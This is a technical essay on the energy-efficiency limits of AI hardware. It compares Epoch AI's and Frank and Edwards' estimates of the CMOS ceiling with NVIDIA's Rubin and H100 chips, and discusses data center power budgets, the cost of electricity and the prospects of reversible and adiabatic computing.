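At 84 millivolts, k is about 8. If 1% of the gates are faulty, a circuit of 100,000 gates then fails with a probability of about 5e-12.

McCourt and colleagues estimate that such circuits could cut the energy of running AI models by a factor of 10 to 100, but they say they haven't shown that a whole chip would work. Their simulations assume ideal transistors, which need only 60 millivolts to change the current by a factor of ten, and include manufacturing faults but not timing errors or thermal noise. To limit leakage, they propose dividing the arithmetic into very short stages so that few transistors are idle. They also propose error-correcting codes for the other errors, one of which uses 19 bits to represent a 12-bit number.

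### The reliability margin

Even a transistor with no leakage would need much more energy than kT ln 2 to switch reliably. A bit protected by an energy barrier of height E flips by chance with a probability of roughly exp(−E/kT) at each opportunity. A chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors and 1.83-gigahertz clock would make about 1.5e19 switches a second, or 4.6e26 a year, if a tenth of its transistors switched in each cycle. Keeping the average to one error a year or fewer requires E to be at least ln(4.6e26) × kT, which is 61 kT, or 89 times Landauer's limit.

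Because the error rate falls exponentially as E rises, the margin doesn't depend much on how many errors are acceptable. Accepting one error a second instead of one a year lowers it only to 44 kT. At 10 kT, though, a calculation with 300 switches would go wrong more than 1% of the time. Mamaluy and colleagues use a margin of 100 kT, or 0.4 aJ, as the practical floor for ordinary logic, and they expect neural networks to work below it because such networks tolerate some errors.

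*Energy efficiency limits of logic and memory* (Agarwal, Cook and colleagues, 2016) examines how far error correction could reduce the minimum energy needed for computation. As the energy per switch falls, errors become more common, and at some point correcting them takes more energy than the lower switching energy saves. The paper's new correction methods lowered the minimum only about twofold compared with existing ones.

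Thermal noise isn't what keeps today's chips above Landauer's limit. The typical noise voltage on a wire with capacitance C is √(kT/C). Freitas, Massarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Taming non-equilibrium thermal fluctuations in subthreshold CMOS circuits*, put the capacitance of circuits made in the latest processes at 300 attofarads or more, which gives less than 4 millivolts of noise. With a 0.7-volt supply, a signal would have to drift 350 millivolts to reach the midpoint between 0 and 1, so noise practically never flips it. At 0.1 volts, the distance is only 50 millivolts. The team also measured circuits running at about 140 millivolts and confirmed a model in which a gate balanced midway between 0 and 1 amplifies the noise, roughly threefold at 155 millivolts. A chip running at 0.1 volts would therefore have a much smaller margin against noise, though probably still enough for most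 gates.

### The Epoch AI ceiling

Ho and colleagues combined these costs into an estimate of the most efficient CMOS chip that anyone could build. They add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L \, L \, N \, V^2$$

Here Q_S is the energy per transistor switch, N_T the number of switches per operation, C_L the capacitance of a wire per meter, L its average length, N the number of wires charged per operation, and V the supply voltage. They estimated a range for each parameter, for 4-bit operations:

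| Parameter | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3e-20 J | 1.7e-19 J | 1e-18 J |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Wires per operation | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per meter | 2e-11 F | 6.3e-11 F | 2e-10 F |
| Wire length | 12.5 nm | 49 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.245 V | 0.6 V |

The middle column is the geometric mean of the two ends, which suits ranges that span factors of ten.

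*Energy per switch.* Ho and colleagues start from Landauer's limit and raise it by one or two orders of magnitude for reliability, guided by earlier papers, including the one by Agarwal and colleagues. They give kT ln 2 as 4e-21 joules, which is actually the value of kT, but the error doesn't affect their range because it comes from the earlier papers. The range runs from about 7 kT to about 240 kT. At the low end, roughly one switch in 1,400 would go wrong, so computing at that energy would work only with heavy error correction or a program that tolerates many errors.

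*Switches per operation.* A compact 4-bit multiplier has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders, or 368 transistors. Ho and colleagues round this down to 300, since designing the circuit as a whole can usually save a few, and assume that a tenth of them switch in a typical cycle, which gives 30. The 10% figure describes whole chips, and a multiplier in constant use is probably busier, so 30 looks too low for a real design. The 3,000 allows for control circuits. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve those operations, that is ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

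*Wires.* Each switch charges at least one wire, so the count is the same as for switches. The capacitance ranges from today's value down to a tenth of it. The low end is generous, since a better insulating material could cut capacitance at most about fourfold. For the length, Ho and colleagues use five times the gate pitch, the distance between neighboring transistors. The longest length, 190 nanometers, assumes a pitch of 38 nanometers, which a 2022 industry roadmap expected by 2037. The shortest assumes a pitch of 2.5 nanometers, for a transistor whose gate is about as long as one repeating unit of a silicon crystal. On the newer 2026 roadmap from imec, a Belgian chip research center, the pitch instead stays at 42 nanometers through several generations and the density gains come from stacking, according to Tom's Hardware.

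The voltage range is 0.1 volts to the 0.6 volts projected in the 2022 roadmap. Ho and colleagues chose the lower bound to exclude the theoretical minimum of 36 millivolts, which they considered unrealistic.

With the middle values, the calculation is short:

- Switching: 1.7e-19 J × 300 = 5.2e-17 J
- Wires: 6.3e-11 F/m × 4.9e-8 m × 300 × (0.245 V)² = 5.6e-17 J

The total is 1.1e-16 joules per operation, or about 9e15 FLOP/J.

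Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from all the ranges many times, and the geometric mean of their results was 4.7e15 FLOP/J at FP4, about half as much. Their result is lower because the energies used by switching and by the wires add. If switching uses ten times its middle value and the wires use a tenth of theirs, the total is about five times the middle total, and the same is true if the two are reversed. A low value for one therefore can't make up for a high value for the other, and most random combinations use more energy than the middle one. This effect alone lowers the central figure to about 5e15. Ho and colleagues also allowed the parameters to be correlated, which widened the spread and probably accounts for the rest of the difference.

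The estimate's standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five either way, so its central range is about 9e14 to 2.4e16 FLOP/J. Ho and colleagues divide the central estimate by 16 to convert it to 16-bit operations, which gives 2.9e14 FLOP/J, or 207 times the H100's rated 1.4e12. They summarize the remaining room for improvement as 50 to 1,000 times.

The paper's printed range for the wires alone, 1.5e13 to 1.3e18 FLOP/J, matches a formula that uses V instead of V². With V², the range is 2.4e13 to 1.3e19. The paper's mean of 4.7e15 is consistent with V², so the main result stands. The treatment of voltage matters a bit more where Ho and colleagues infer today's wire length from the H100's power. They use 1 volt and get 240 nanometers per transistor. Using 0.7 volts, squared, would give about 490 and double the wire lengths in their range.

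Others sometimes misquote this limit. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review, cites the paper for a CMOS minimum of about 100 femtojoules (1e-13 joules) per operation, but the cited paper's central estimates are 0.2 femtojoules at 4 bits and 3.4 femtojoules at 16 bits.

### What the estimate leaves out

The largest omission is memory. Ho and colleagues treat the wires inside the arithmetic unit as representative, though they note that real chips also have to fetch numbers from much farther away. By their figures, reading one bit from a memory chip now takes about 5 picojoules (5e-12 joules), so reading a 4-bit number takes about 100,000 times as much energy as an operation at the ceiling. Unless memory improves enormously, a chip could approach the ceiling only if it used each number it fetched for roughly 100,000 operations.

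They also leave out leakage because they calculate that it would be negligible unless the voltage is too low. But their range goes down to 0.1 volts, and leakage cancelled nearly all the energy savings in Intel's test processor at 0.28 volts. If 0.3 volts were the lowest practical voltage, the middle estimate for the wires would triple and the hand calculation would fall from 9e15 to about 4.6e15 FLOP/J. The very short stages that McCourt and colleagues propose might avoid this.

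The conversion between precisions is also uncertain. Dividing by 16 assumes that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, as the gate count of a simple multiplier does. Adders and wires grow only in proportion to the number of bits, and the rated speeds of actual chips roughly follow this pattern. If energy did too, the FP16 ceiling would be 1.2e15 FLOP/J, more than 800 times the H100's efficiency. The true ceiling is probably between the two estimates.

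The ceiling applies only to conventional machines. Ho and colleagues exclude analog computing, optical links, reversible circuits, designs that compute inside the memory, and engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes. Excluding nanotubes makes little difference to the voltage, because the transistors in *Scaling carbon nanotube complementary transistors to 5-nm gate lengths* (2017) ran at 0.4 volts, which is inside the range. Switches that get around the 60-millivolt rule could matter more. In a tunnel transistor, electrons pass through the barrier instead of over it, so the current can change more steeply with voltage. *Minimum Energy Digital Computing With Steep Subthreshold Swing Tunnel FETs* shows that the lowest achievable energy falls in proportion to the millivolts needed to change the current tenfold.

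### Frank's estimate of ten times

Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, gives a far smaller number. In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, he and Edwards (2023) said that conventional CMOS was only about ten times away from its device-level limits.

Frank and Edwards estimate that switching a typical logic node, meaning a gate's output and everything it drives, took about 490 aJ in 2022 and will take about 240 aJ in 2037 if the industry follows its roadmap. Lowering the voltage to 0.245 volts would reduce this to 40 aJ, 12 times less than in 2022. At that voltage, the energy in each transistor channel would be only about 27 kT, corresponding to a handful of electrons, and they expect thermal noise to cause trouble below that level. The whole node uses hundreds of times more energy than a single channel because a gate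 contains several channels and also has to charge the capacitance of wires and other gates' inputs. In *Advanced Logic Transistor Innovation Towards "Beyond 2nm" Technology*, Hiramoto and Wakabayashi use the 2024 edition of the roadmap and also find that gains in switching energy have slowed, which they attribute to physical limits and this kind of extra capacitance.

Some of the difference from Epoch AI's estimate of 207 comes from what each estimate counts. Frank and Edwards measure energy per switch, but a chip can also improve through designs that use fewer switches per operation. They compare ASCI Red and Frontier, two supercomputers that each led the world rankings, and find that efficiency rose about 41,600-fold between 1997 and 2022. They attribute a roughly 200-fold gain to better devices and a 208-fold gain to better design. If the tenfold overhead that Ho and colleagues found in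 the H100 could also be eliminated, a tenfold gain from devices and another tenfold from design would give a 100-fold improvement, well within the spread around 207.

That doesn't fully reconcile them, because the two estimates also differ in the energy per switch. The roadmap's standard node drives three other gates, or at least six transistors, so 40 aJ per node is about 7 aJ per transistor. The middle case in the Epoch AI model has the same voltage, 0.245 volts, but only about 0.36 aJ per transistor, including the wire. With 300 switches per operation, Frank's figure gives about 5e14 FP4 operations per joule, a ninth of Epoch AI's mean.

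At equal voltage, the difference must come from capacitance. Epoch AI's middle case implies a gate pitch of about 10 nanometers, a quarter of the pitch on imec's roadmap, and wires with a third of today's capacitance per meter. Physics might allow such a circuit, since a node driving six of these transistors would still keep its signal about 65 kT from the midpoint between 0 and 1, about the margin that reliable operation needs. Frank and Edwards would object that each channel would hold far too little energy. However, they say only that channel fluctuations "could" affect devices on short timescales, and a fluctuation in one channel may average out over the much larger node.

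For the next ten years or so, Frank's number seems the better guide to what device improvements can achieve, since it is based on transistors that manufacturers plan to build. Getting much beyond it with ordinary transistors would probably require lower voltages. At 0.1 volts, Frank's 40 aJ node would use about 7 aJ, or roughly 1 aJ per transistor, which is within a factor of three of Epoch AI's middle case. So far, the evidence that large arithmetic circuits can work at that voltage comes from simulations by McCourt and colleagues.

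## How close current AI hardware is to the limits

NVIDIA's newest AI chip, the Rubin GPU, went into full production in 2026. It is roughly 120 to 530 times less efficient than Epoch AI's central estimate of the CMOS ceiling, depending on the number format and how much of the system is counted. These figures assume the chip runs at its rated speed, so the gap is larger for real workloads.

### A 100-megawatt site

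According to NVIDIA's specifications, a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which together do up to 1.6e20 FLOP/s at FP16 and 1.4e21 at FP4. At 1e8 watts, that is 1.6e12 FLOP/J at FP16 and 1.4e13 at FP4. The ceiling is about 2.9e14 at FP16 and 4.7e15 at FP4, or about 180 and 340 times higher. The gap is wider at FP4 because the ceiling is 16 times higher than at FP16, while Rubin's rated speed is less than nine times higher.

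NVIDIA also advertises 2e21 FLOP/s at FP4 for inference. That figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips, so it depends on how many zeros the model's numbers contain. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that many engineers doubt the feature will work well. The lower figure is safer because it assumes the chip performs every multiplication.

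Even the lower number is optimistic for a whole site, because the 40,000 GPUs could not all run at full speed on 100 megawatts. At the highest power setting, NVIDIA allows 227 kilowatts for a rack of 72 GPUs, or 3.2 kilowatts per GPU, so the racks alone would need 126 megawatts. NVIDIA fits 40,000 GPUs into 100 megawatts with a system called MaxLPS, which caps each GPU's power and shifts unused power between racks. In NVIDIA's tests on an inference workload, this cut the power reserved for a Rubin rack from 136 to 101 kilowatts without reducing its output. Inference can often run under a cap without slowing down because the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for memory. Training keeps them busier, and NVIDIA says it leaves less room for savings.

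The site would need about 158 megawatts to run every GPU at its peak, if a fifth of the power went to cooling and other overhead, as in NVIDIA's published sample budget. Efficiency would then be 1.0e12 FLOP/J at FP16 and 8.9e12 at FP4, which is 290 and 530 times below the ceiling. The H100 reaches 6.7e11 at FP16 when its share of server and building power is included, so Rubin is 1.5 to 2.4 times as efficient on this basis.

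### The chip alone

NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet lists no power rating for the Rubin GPU, though its performance charts are based on an assumed 1,800 watts, according to their footnotes. Chu and colleagues describe two default settings, one at 1,800 watts for the best performance per watt and one at 2,300 watts for the most speed. The faster setting raises a rack's power draw by 20% but its performance by much less.

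The 2,300-watt setting seems to have been a late addition. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* attributes the increase to competition from AMD's MI455X, which analysts expected to draw about 1,700 watts. If so, NVIDIA gave up some efficiency to sell a faster chip.

| Format | H100, chip only | Rubin, chip only | Rubin, 100 MW site | CMOS ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
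| FP16 | 1.4e12 | 1.7e12 to 2.2e12 | 1.6e12 | 2.9e14 |
| FP8 | 2.8e12 | 7.6e12 to 9.7e12 | 7.0e12 | 1.2e15 |
| FP4 | not supported | 1.5e13 to 1.9e13 | 1.4e13 | 4.7e15 |

The lower efficiency figures for Rubin divide its rated speed by 2,300 watts, and the higher ones divide it by 1,800 watts. The higher figures probably overstate its efficiency slightly, since the chip is unlikely to reach its rated speed at 1,800 watts. At the chip boundary, Rubin's efficiency is 130 to 170 times below the ceiling at FP16 and 240 to 310 times below it at FP4.

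One FP4 operation on Rubin takes 51 to 66 femtojoules. That is already below the mistaken 100-femtojoule floor in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, so the review's claim that progress is flattening because chips are approaching that floor can't be right.

Rubin is not clearly ahead of every rival at FP16. In October 2024, Epoch AI put Meta's MTIA chip at up to 2.1e12 FLOP/J in that format, which is within Rubin's efficiency range. At FP4, the closest 2026 competitor is probably the MI455X. If it draws 1.7 kilowatts, it would need 2.6e16 to 3.3e16 FLOP/s to match Rubin's efficiency.

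### Shorter numbers and better circuits

Rubin performs 11 to 14 times as many operations per joule in FP4 as the H100 does in FP16. How much of that gain came from the shorter number format depends on the format used to compare the two chips.

At FP16, Rubin is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, and the remaining factor of nearly nine comes from lower precision. At FP8, Rubin is 2.7 to 3.4 times as efficient, and lower precision accounts for a factor of four, with a factor of two from FP16 to FP8 and another from FP8 to FP4.

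The results differ because, as Chu and colleagues explain, NVIDIA doubled the width of Rubin's processing blocks for FP4 and FP8 but kept the FP16 width the same as in Blackwell, the previous generation. Rubin has 224 of these blocks, each of which can do 32,768 FP4 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. At two operations per step and 2.38 billion cycles a second, that comes to 3.5e16 FP4 FLOP/s. Because the FP16 width did not change, FP16 speed rose only 1.6-fold over Blackwell. Power rose at least as much, from Blackwell's 1,000–1,400 watts to Rubin's 2,300, so FP16 efficiency at full power has not improved.

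FP8 is the fairer basis for comparison because NVIDIA designed both chips to run it well. At FP8, better circuits and design gave about a threefold gain in four years, or 28 to 36% a year. A developer who still trains at FP16 would gain little from Rubin's arithmetic without switching formats.

Precision can be halved only twice more, from four bits to one. If each halving doubled the operations per joule, as the step from FP8 to FP4 does on Rubin, the total gain would be fourfold, or about four years of progress at 40% a year. Some of that gain would probably be lost, because a model that uses lower-precision numbers usually needs more of them to do the same job, and certain steps need high precision.

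### Koomey's law and the years remaining

Koomey's law is the observation that computations per joule double at a steady rate. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey writes that a 2011 study he co-wrote found a doubling every 1.6 years since the start of the computer age. When he looked only at the years after 2000, the doubling time was 2.6 years. He attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling.

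Gains in supercomputer efficiency have slowed too. *Evolution of computing energy efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) found that the best efficiency doubled every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023. According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), the most efficient supercomputer went from 4.5e9 FLOP/J in late 2013 to 6.5e10 in 2023, and the last few rankings showed little further improvement. These rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, so shorter number formats can't have contributed to the gains.

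Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI chips improves faster, by about 40% a year, which doubles it every two years. Its topic page *AI energy use*, with entries up to September 2026, still gives that rate. However, Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for GPUs compared at FP32 over 15 years, or about 29% a year. Together with the FP8 comparison between the H100 and Rubin, this suggests that efficiency at a fixed number format improves by roughly 30% a year and that the rest of the 40% comes from changing formats.

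The table shows how long each rate would take to use up the remaining room for improvement, starting from the H100 in 2022. The gains of 50, 200 and 1,000 times are Ho and colleagues' low, central and high estimates.

| Gain still available | At 40% a year | At 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 12 years (2034) | 15 years (2037) |
| 200 times | 16 years (2038) | 20 years (2042) |
| 1,000 times | 21 years (2043) | 26 years (2048) |

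FP16 efficiency is already behind this schedule. Four years of 40% annual gains would have made Rubin 3.8 times as efficient as the H100 and cut the gap from 207 to about 54, but the gap is still at least 130.

More basically, efficiency is unlikely to approach the ceiling smoothly because the sources of past gains are running down at different speeds. Frank and Edwards credit better devices with a 200-fold gain between 1997 and 2022, or 24% a year, and design improved about as fast. The device gains on their industry roadmap to 2037 come to only 5% a year. If design kept improving at its old pace, the two together would still give about 30% a year, but only for about 11 years, by which time design would have removed all of the H100's roughly tenfold transistor overhead. After that, only the 5% would be left, unless engineers found a way to run large circuits at much lower voltages.

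The most likely path is therefore a decade or so of fairly fast improvement, followed by a sharp slowdown well short of the ceiling. A breakthrough such as reliable logic at 0.1 volts would change that, probably through a jump in efficiency over one or two chip generations. The ceiling is uncertain by a factor of five either way, so the dates in the table could easily be off by five years.

### Where the energy goes

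Epoch AI broke down the power use of data centers built around NVIDIA's GB200, a Blackwell system, at peak load:

| Part of the site | Share of power |
|---|---|
| GPUs, including their memory | 41% |
| Rest of the server, such as CPUs and links between chips | 22% |
| Network switches and other computing equipment | 9% |
| Cooling, power conversion and lighting | 29% |

(The shares add to 101% because of rounding.) NVIDIA's sample budget is similar. Of 100 megawatts, 20 go to facility overhead, 10 are lost in the racks, 10 are lost to failures and restarts, and 60 are left for AI computation.

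Arithmetic uses a minority of the GPU's power. Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules for an FP16 operation on chips of the H100's generation. At the H100's full speed, that comes to roughly 150 of its 700 watts. Moving and storing data uses most of the rest. Sending one bit across the chip takes about 600 femtojoules, so moving a 16-bit number that far takes as much energy as 64 operations on it. Designers keep these transfers rare by passing numbers between neighboring arithmetic units.

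Reading from the memory stacks beside the chip takes even more energy, about 5 picojoules per bit. At that rate, running Rubin's memory at its full speed of 19.2 trillion bytes a second would take about 770 watts, a third of the chip's maximum power. Newer memory probably uses less energy per bit, so the true share is likely somewhat lower. Even with memory at full speed, Rubin has to use each 4-bit number it fetches about 900 times to keep its FP4 units busy. The links to other GPUs carry less data and, at 1 to 10 picojoules per bit, would add roughly 25 to 240 watts.

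These shares limit what any single improvement can do. If a part takes a fraction s of the energy and a new device makes that part g times as efficient, the whole system improves by

$$\text{total gain} = \frac{1}{1 - s + s/g} \le \frac{1}{1-s}$$

If one part of a system uses 30% of the energy, even eliminating that use would make the whole system only about 1.4 times (1/0.7) as efficient. A tenfold gain requires improving parts that together use at least 90% of the energy. For a 200-fold gain, every part that uses more than 0.5% today has to improve.

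Based on the shares above, a device that did a GPU's arithmetic using no energy would save 21% of the GPU's energy and a little under 9% of the site's. Cooling and power conversion would also use less energy, because they scale with the power they serve, so the total saving would be about 12%, making the site 1.14 times as efficient. A laboratory result that makes arithmetic a hundred times as efficient would therefore save little energy overall if the numbers still have to travel to and from ordinary memory.

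Improvements to the data center building would also bring limited savings. Eliminating cooling and conversion losses would make a site with the peak overhead in Epoch AI's breakdown 1.4 times as energy efficient. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that earlier savings came largely from moving work out of inefficient company server rooms into modern data centers, where the AI companies started.

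### Tokens per joule

People who buy AI hardware for inference care more about tokens per joule than FLOP/J. The two are related by

$$\text{tokens per joule} = \frac{\text{FLOP/J} \times \text{utilization}}{\text{FLOP per token}}$$

Hardware physics limits only the FLOP/J term. Developers can raise tokens per joule without a new chip by making a smaller model that works just as well or by keeping the arithmetic units busier.

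NVIDIA advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt for Rubin as for the GB200 when running the open model Kimi K2 Thinking. The figure is a projection that NVIDIA marks as subject to change, and it is the best case on a chart covering a range of response speeds. Rubin's FP4 speed is 3.5 times that of the GB200, but its power is also much higher, so FLOP/J improved only about twofold. Most of the claimed gain must come from elsewhere. Rubin has more than twice the memory speed and twice the bandwidth between GPUs, which matter most when each user wants a fast reply. In a similar tenfold comparison of its eight-GPU servers, NVIDIA counts the benefit of skipping zeros for Rubin but not for the older chips.

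In practice, chips generate far fewer tokens per joule than you would expect from their FLOP/J. A model like Beam, with 23.4 billion active parameters, needs about 4.7e10 FLOP to generate a token, so a chip at 1.4e13 FLOP/J and full utilization would generate 300 tokens per joule. The axis of NVIDIA's chart for Kimi K2 Thinking ends at 5 tokens per joule. Kimi is a bigger model and has to process a long prompt before it answers, but much of the gap comes from memory. The chip has to read the active parameters from memory again for each token, so its arithmetic units sit idle unless it serves many users at once.

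The two quantities are also diverging across the whole industry. According to Epoch AI's data page *AI chips*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity, counted in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold.

Better software can also reduce energy use. *Energy Use of AI Inference* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues) estimates that a typical query to a model with more than 200 billion parameters takes 0.34 watt-hours on H100 servers. Improving the model, the serving software or the hardware would each cut that by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5, and improving all three could plausibly cut it 8- to 20-fold. But the paper finds that a query needing 15 times as many tokens takes 4.32 watt-hours, 13 times as much, so longer reasoning can cancel the savings.

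Tokens are also an imperfect measure, since one model may need ten times as many as another to solve the same problem. Hazy Research's *Intelligence Per Watt* (2025) instead measures accurate answers per watt for models small enough to run on a local computer. This measure comes closest to what users want, but it depends on the choice of questions, and no one can derive a physical limit for it.

### Electricity as a share of cost

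Five years of electricity for an H100 costs about a tenth of the chip's 2023 price, which Epoch AI puts at $30,000. Running the chip at 700 watts for five years takes 31,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $3,100 at 10 cents each.

Electricity costs have since risen as a share of the GPU's price. Epoch AI's data imply a price of around $42,000 for the GB300, the later version of Blackwell. With operations weighted by their number of bits, it does 3.8 times as much computation as a $26,000 H100 and 2.3 times as much per dollar. At 1,400 watts, five years of electricity costs about $6,100, or 15% of the price. For Rubin, the electricity would cost $7,900 at the lower power setting and $10,100 at the higher one. Rubin would have to sell for $80,000 to $100,000 per GPU to bring the share back down to a tenth.

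These figures leave out the power for the rest of the site. Including it roughly doubles the H100's electricity cost to $6,400. For Rubin, the total would be $11,000 using NVIDIA's figure of 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, or $17,000 if every GPU ran at its peak. But the buyer also pays for servers, networking and the building, which lowers electricity's share of the total cost. Ostrovsky still describes energy costs in 2026 as small relative to hardware costs.

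At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip that did the same work as Rubin on half the energy would save its owner at most about $8,600 over five years.

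## Reversible computing

Epoch AI's CMOS ceiling applies to chips that turn their signal energy into heat at every switch. A reversible computer erases no information, so its circuits can return most of that energy to the power supply for reuse. In principle, such a machine could exceed the ceiling, and Landauer's limit sets no minimum on the heat it produces. Specialists project efficiency gains of several thousand times, but the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply saved only about 30% of the energy on an adder.

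### Bennett's method

Landauer saw that a machine could avoid erasing anything by recording every step, but the record would soon fill its memory. He concluded that the idea was a dead end, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* His IBM colleague Charles Bennett then found a way to clear the record without erasing it. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, described a computation in three stages:

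1. Run the computation forward and keep every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the computation backward, undoing each step, until the scratch memory is blank again.

Running the computation backward leaves only the input and the answer. This works because the machine can recalculate every scratch bit, so it never has to reset a bit whose value is unknown.

The gates must also be able to run backward, which an AND gate can't do. The usual example of a reversible gate is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Using the gate twice restores the original bits, so it loses no information. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two.

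Suppose a circuit has to check whether three bits x, y and z are all 1. It has a scratch bit s and a result bit r, both starting at 0. If x, y and z are in fact all 1, the bits change as follows:

| Gate | s | r |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Flip s if x and y are both 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flip r if s and z are both 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip s if x and y are both 1 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary circuit needs two AND gates for this. The reversible one needs three gates, the last of which clears s. Otherwise s would still hold "x AND y", and the machine would have to erase that bit before using s again. The middle gate writes the answer into a fresh bit, so the circuit doesn't need a separate copying step.

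The arithmetic in AI models suits reversible computing fairly well. Most of it consists of adding a product to a running total, which a machine can undo by subtracting the same product. Floating-point rounding prevents this by discarding digits, so a reversible design would have to keep those digits temporarily or use whole numbers.

Bennett's method roughly doubles the running time, and the record grows with the length of the computation. In 1989 Bennett showed how to trade time against memory by saving snapshots and clearing most of them along the way. For a computation of 1,024 equal segments, saving a snapshot after every segment takes 1,024 snapshots and about twice the original work. The machine can instead run 32 segments, go back to clear all but the last snapshot, and treat those 32 as one block. Doing the same with 32 blocks takes only 63 snapshots at a time, but 3.9 times the original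 work. Splitting the computation in half repeatedly takes 11 snapshots at a time and 58 times the work. A chip can probably avoid the worst of this tradeoff by clearing its scratch bits after each multiplication, which keeps the record short.

Logical reversibility doesn't save energy by itself. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) points out that chips lose 30 to 60% of their energy in wires and the repeaters that boost signals along them, even though a wire is already logically reversible, since the bit that goes in comes out. To save energy, engineers also have to change how the chip charges its wires.

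### Charging a wire slowly

An ordinary gate connects a wire to the full supply voltage all at once and loses ½CV² as heat. If the supply voltage instead rises gradually, the wire's voltage follows just behind it, and little voltage is left across the transistor. Engineers call this adiabatic charging. A ramp that lasts a time T needs a current of CV/T, and a transistor with resistance R then produces

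$$E = \left(\frac{CV}{T}\right)^2 R\,T = \frac{RC}{T}\,CV^2$$

Raising the voltage on a wire steadily from 0 to V over a time T dissipates about (RC/T)CV², where R is the resistance and C is the capacitance. RC is the wire's natural charging time, typically a few picoseconds, and the formula holds when T is several times longer than that. At T = 20RC, the loss is a tenth of the usual ½CV², and doubling T halves it.

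To recover the energy, the circuit connects the charged wire to a supply at the same voltage and ramps the supply down. If the wire is at 0 when the supply is at V, connecting them causes the same rush of current as in an ordinary chip. The circuit can avoid this only if information elsewhere in the machine shows whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1. This requirement links energy recovery to reversible logic, and the energy that can be lost is all the energy stored on the wire, which is thousands of times kT ln 2. Conversely, Frank and Edwards note that a circuit that switches in a perfectly adiabatic way must also be logically reversible.

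A talk from Sandia National Laboratories (2022) credits Younis and Knight with the first fully adiabatic CMOS logic for general sequential circuits, in 1993. Its overhead included four clock phases and four wires for each signal. In *Energy Recovery and Logical Reversibility in Adiabatic CMOS Multiplier* (2013), Hänninen, Lu and colleagues simulated a multiplier that does Bennett's backward run electrically. Power ramps up through the circuit stage by stage, and each stage holds its inputs until the product is ready. Then power ramps down in the reverse order. This needs few extra gates, but the circuit can't start on the next product until the ramp-down finishes.

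The power supply has to take back energy from the chip and deliver it again, which an ordinary supply can't do. The usual solution is a resonator, a circuit in which energy moves back and forth between a coil and the chip's capacitance. Adiabatic logic works best with a wave that ramps up, stays level, ramps down and stays level again, and this wave serves as both power supply and clock. Sandia's design produces this wave by adding several sine waves from coupled coils.

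Resonators lose some energy on every swing. *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing*, a white paper from the reversible-chip developer Vaire, measures this loss with a recovery factor, the energy the logic uses per cycle divided by the energy lost as heat. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1. A factor of 2 means half the energy is recovered, and in general the fraction of energy saved is 1 − 1/(recovery factor).

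### The best speed

The ramp formula seems to allow any saving at all if the chip runs slowly enough. Leakage prevents this, because a slower chip leaks for longer during each operation. If R_off is the resistance of a transistor that is off, the total loss is about

$$E(T) = \frac{RC}{T}\,CV^2 + \frac{V^2}{R_{off}}\,T$$

The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

$$T = C\sqrt{R\,R_{off}}, \qquad E_{min} = 2\,CV^2\sqrt{R/R_{off}}$$

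At the best speed, half of the energy lost goes to leakage, which is the share Frank and Edwards allow for in their adiabatic designs. The largest possible gain over ½CV² is a quarter of the square root of R_off/R. A transistor that conducts 100,000 times better when on than when off gives a gain of about 80, with ramps about 300 times longer than RC. A gain of 4,000 would need an R_off/R ratio of about 2.6e8. At 60 millivolts for each factor of ten, that takes roughly half a volt, so a designer can't combine the largest savings from slow ramps with the largest savings from low voltage.

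People often confuse energy and power when they describe these savings. FirstPrinciples quotes Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, as saying that slowing the clock by a factor of two cuts energy by a factor of four. This is true of power but not of the energy for each operation. The table compares chips at half the clock rate, with the voltage unchanged and leakage small enough to ignore:

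| At half the clock rate | Ordinary chip | Adiabatic chip |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | half | half |
| Energy per operation | the same | half |
| Power | half | a quarter |

Two adiabatic chips running at half speed therefore do the work of one at full speed using half the electricity, as the FirstPrinciples article correctly concludes. If the energy per operation really fell fourfold, the two chips would need only a quarter of the electricity.

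### Many slow machines

In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli proposed computing with ideal billiard balls, which would need no energy after the first push. Bennett replied that even the gravity of turbulent gas around nearby stars would throw the balls off course within about a hundred collisions. A real machine has to keep correcting such errors, and the corrections produce heat.

Earley (2022) proved in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* that for any computer in thermal contact with its surroundings, the heat per operation multiplied by the time per operation can't fall below a constant. Halving the speed can therefore at best halve the heat per operation, as with the ramped wire. The proof doesn't show how close a silicon chip can get to this bound.

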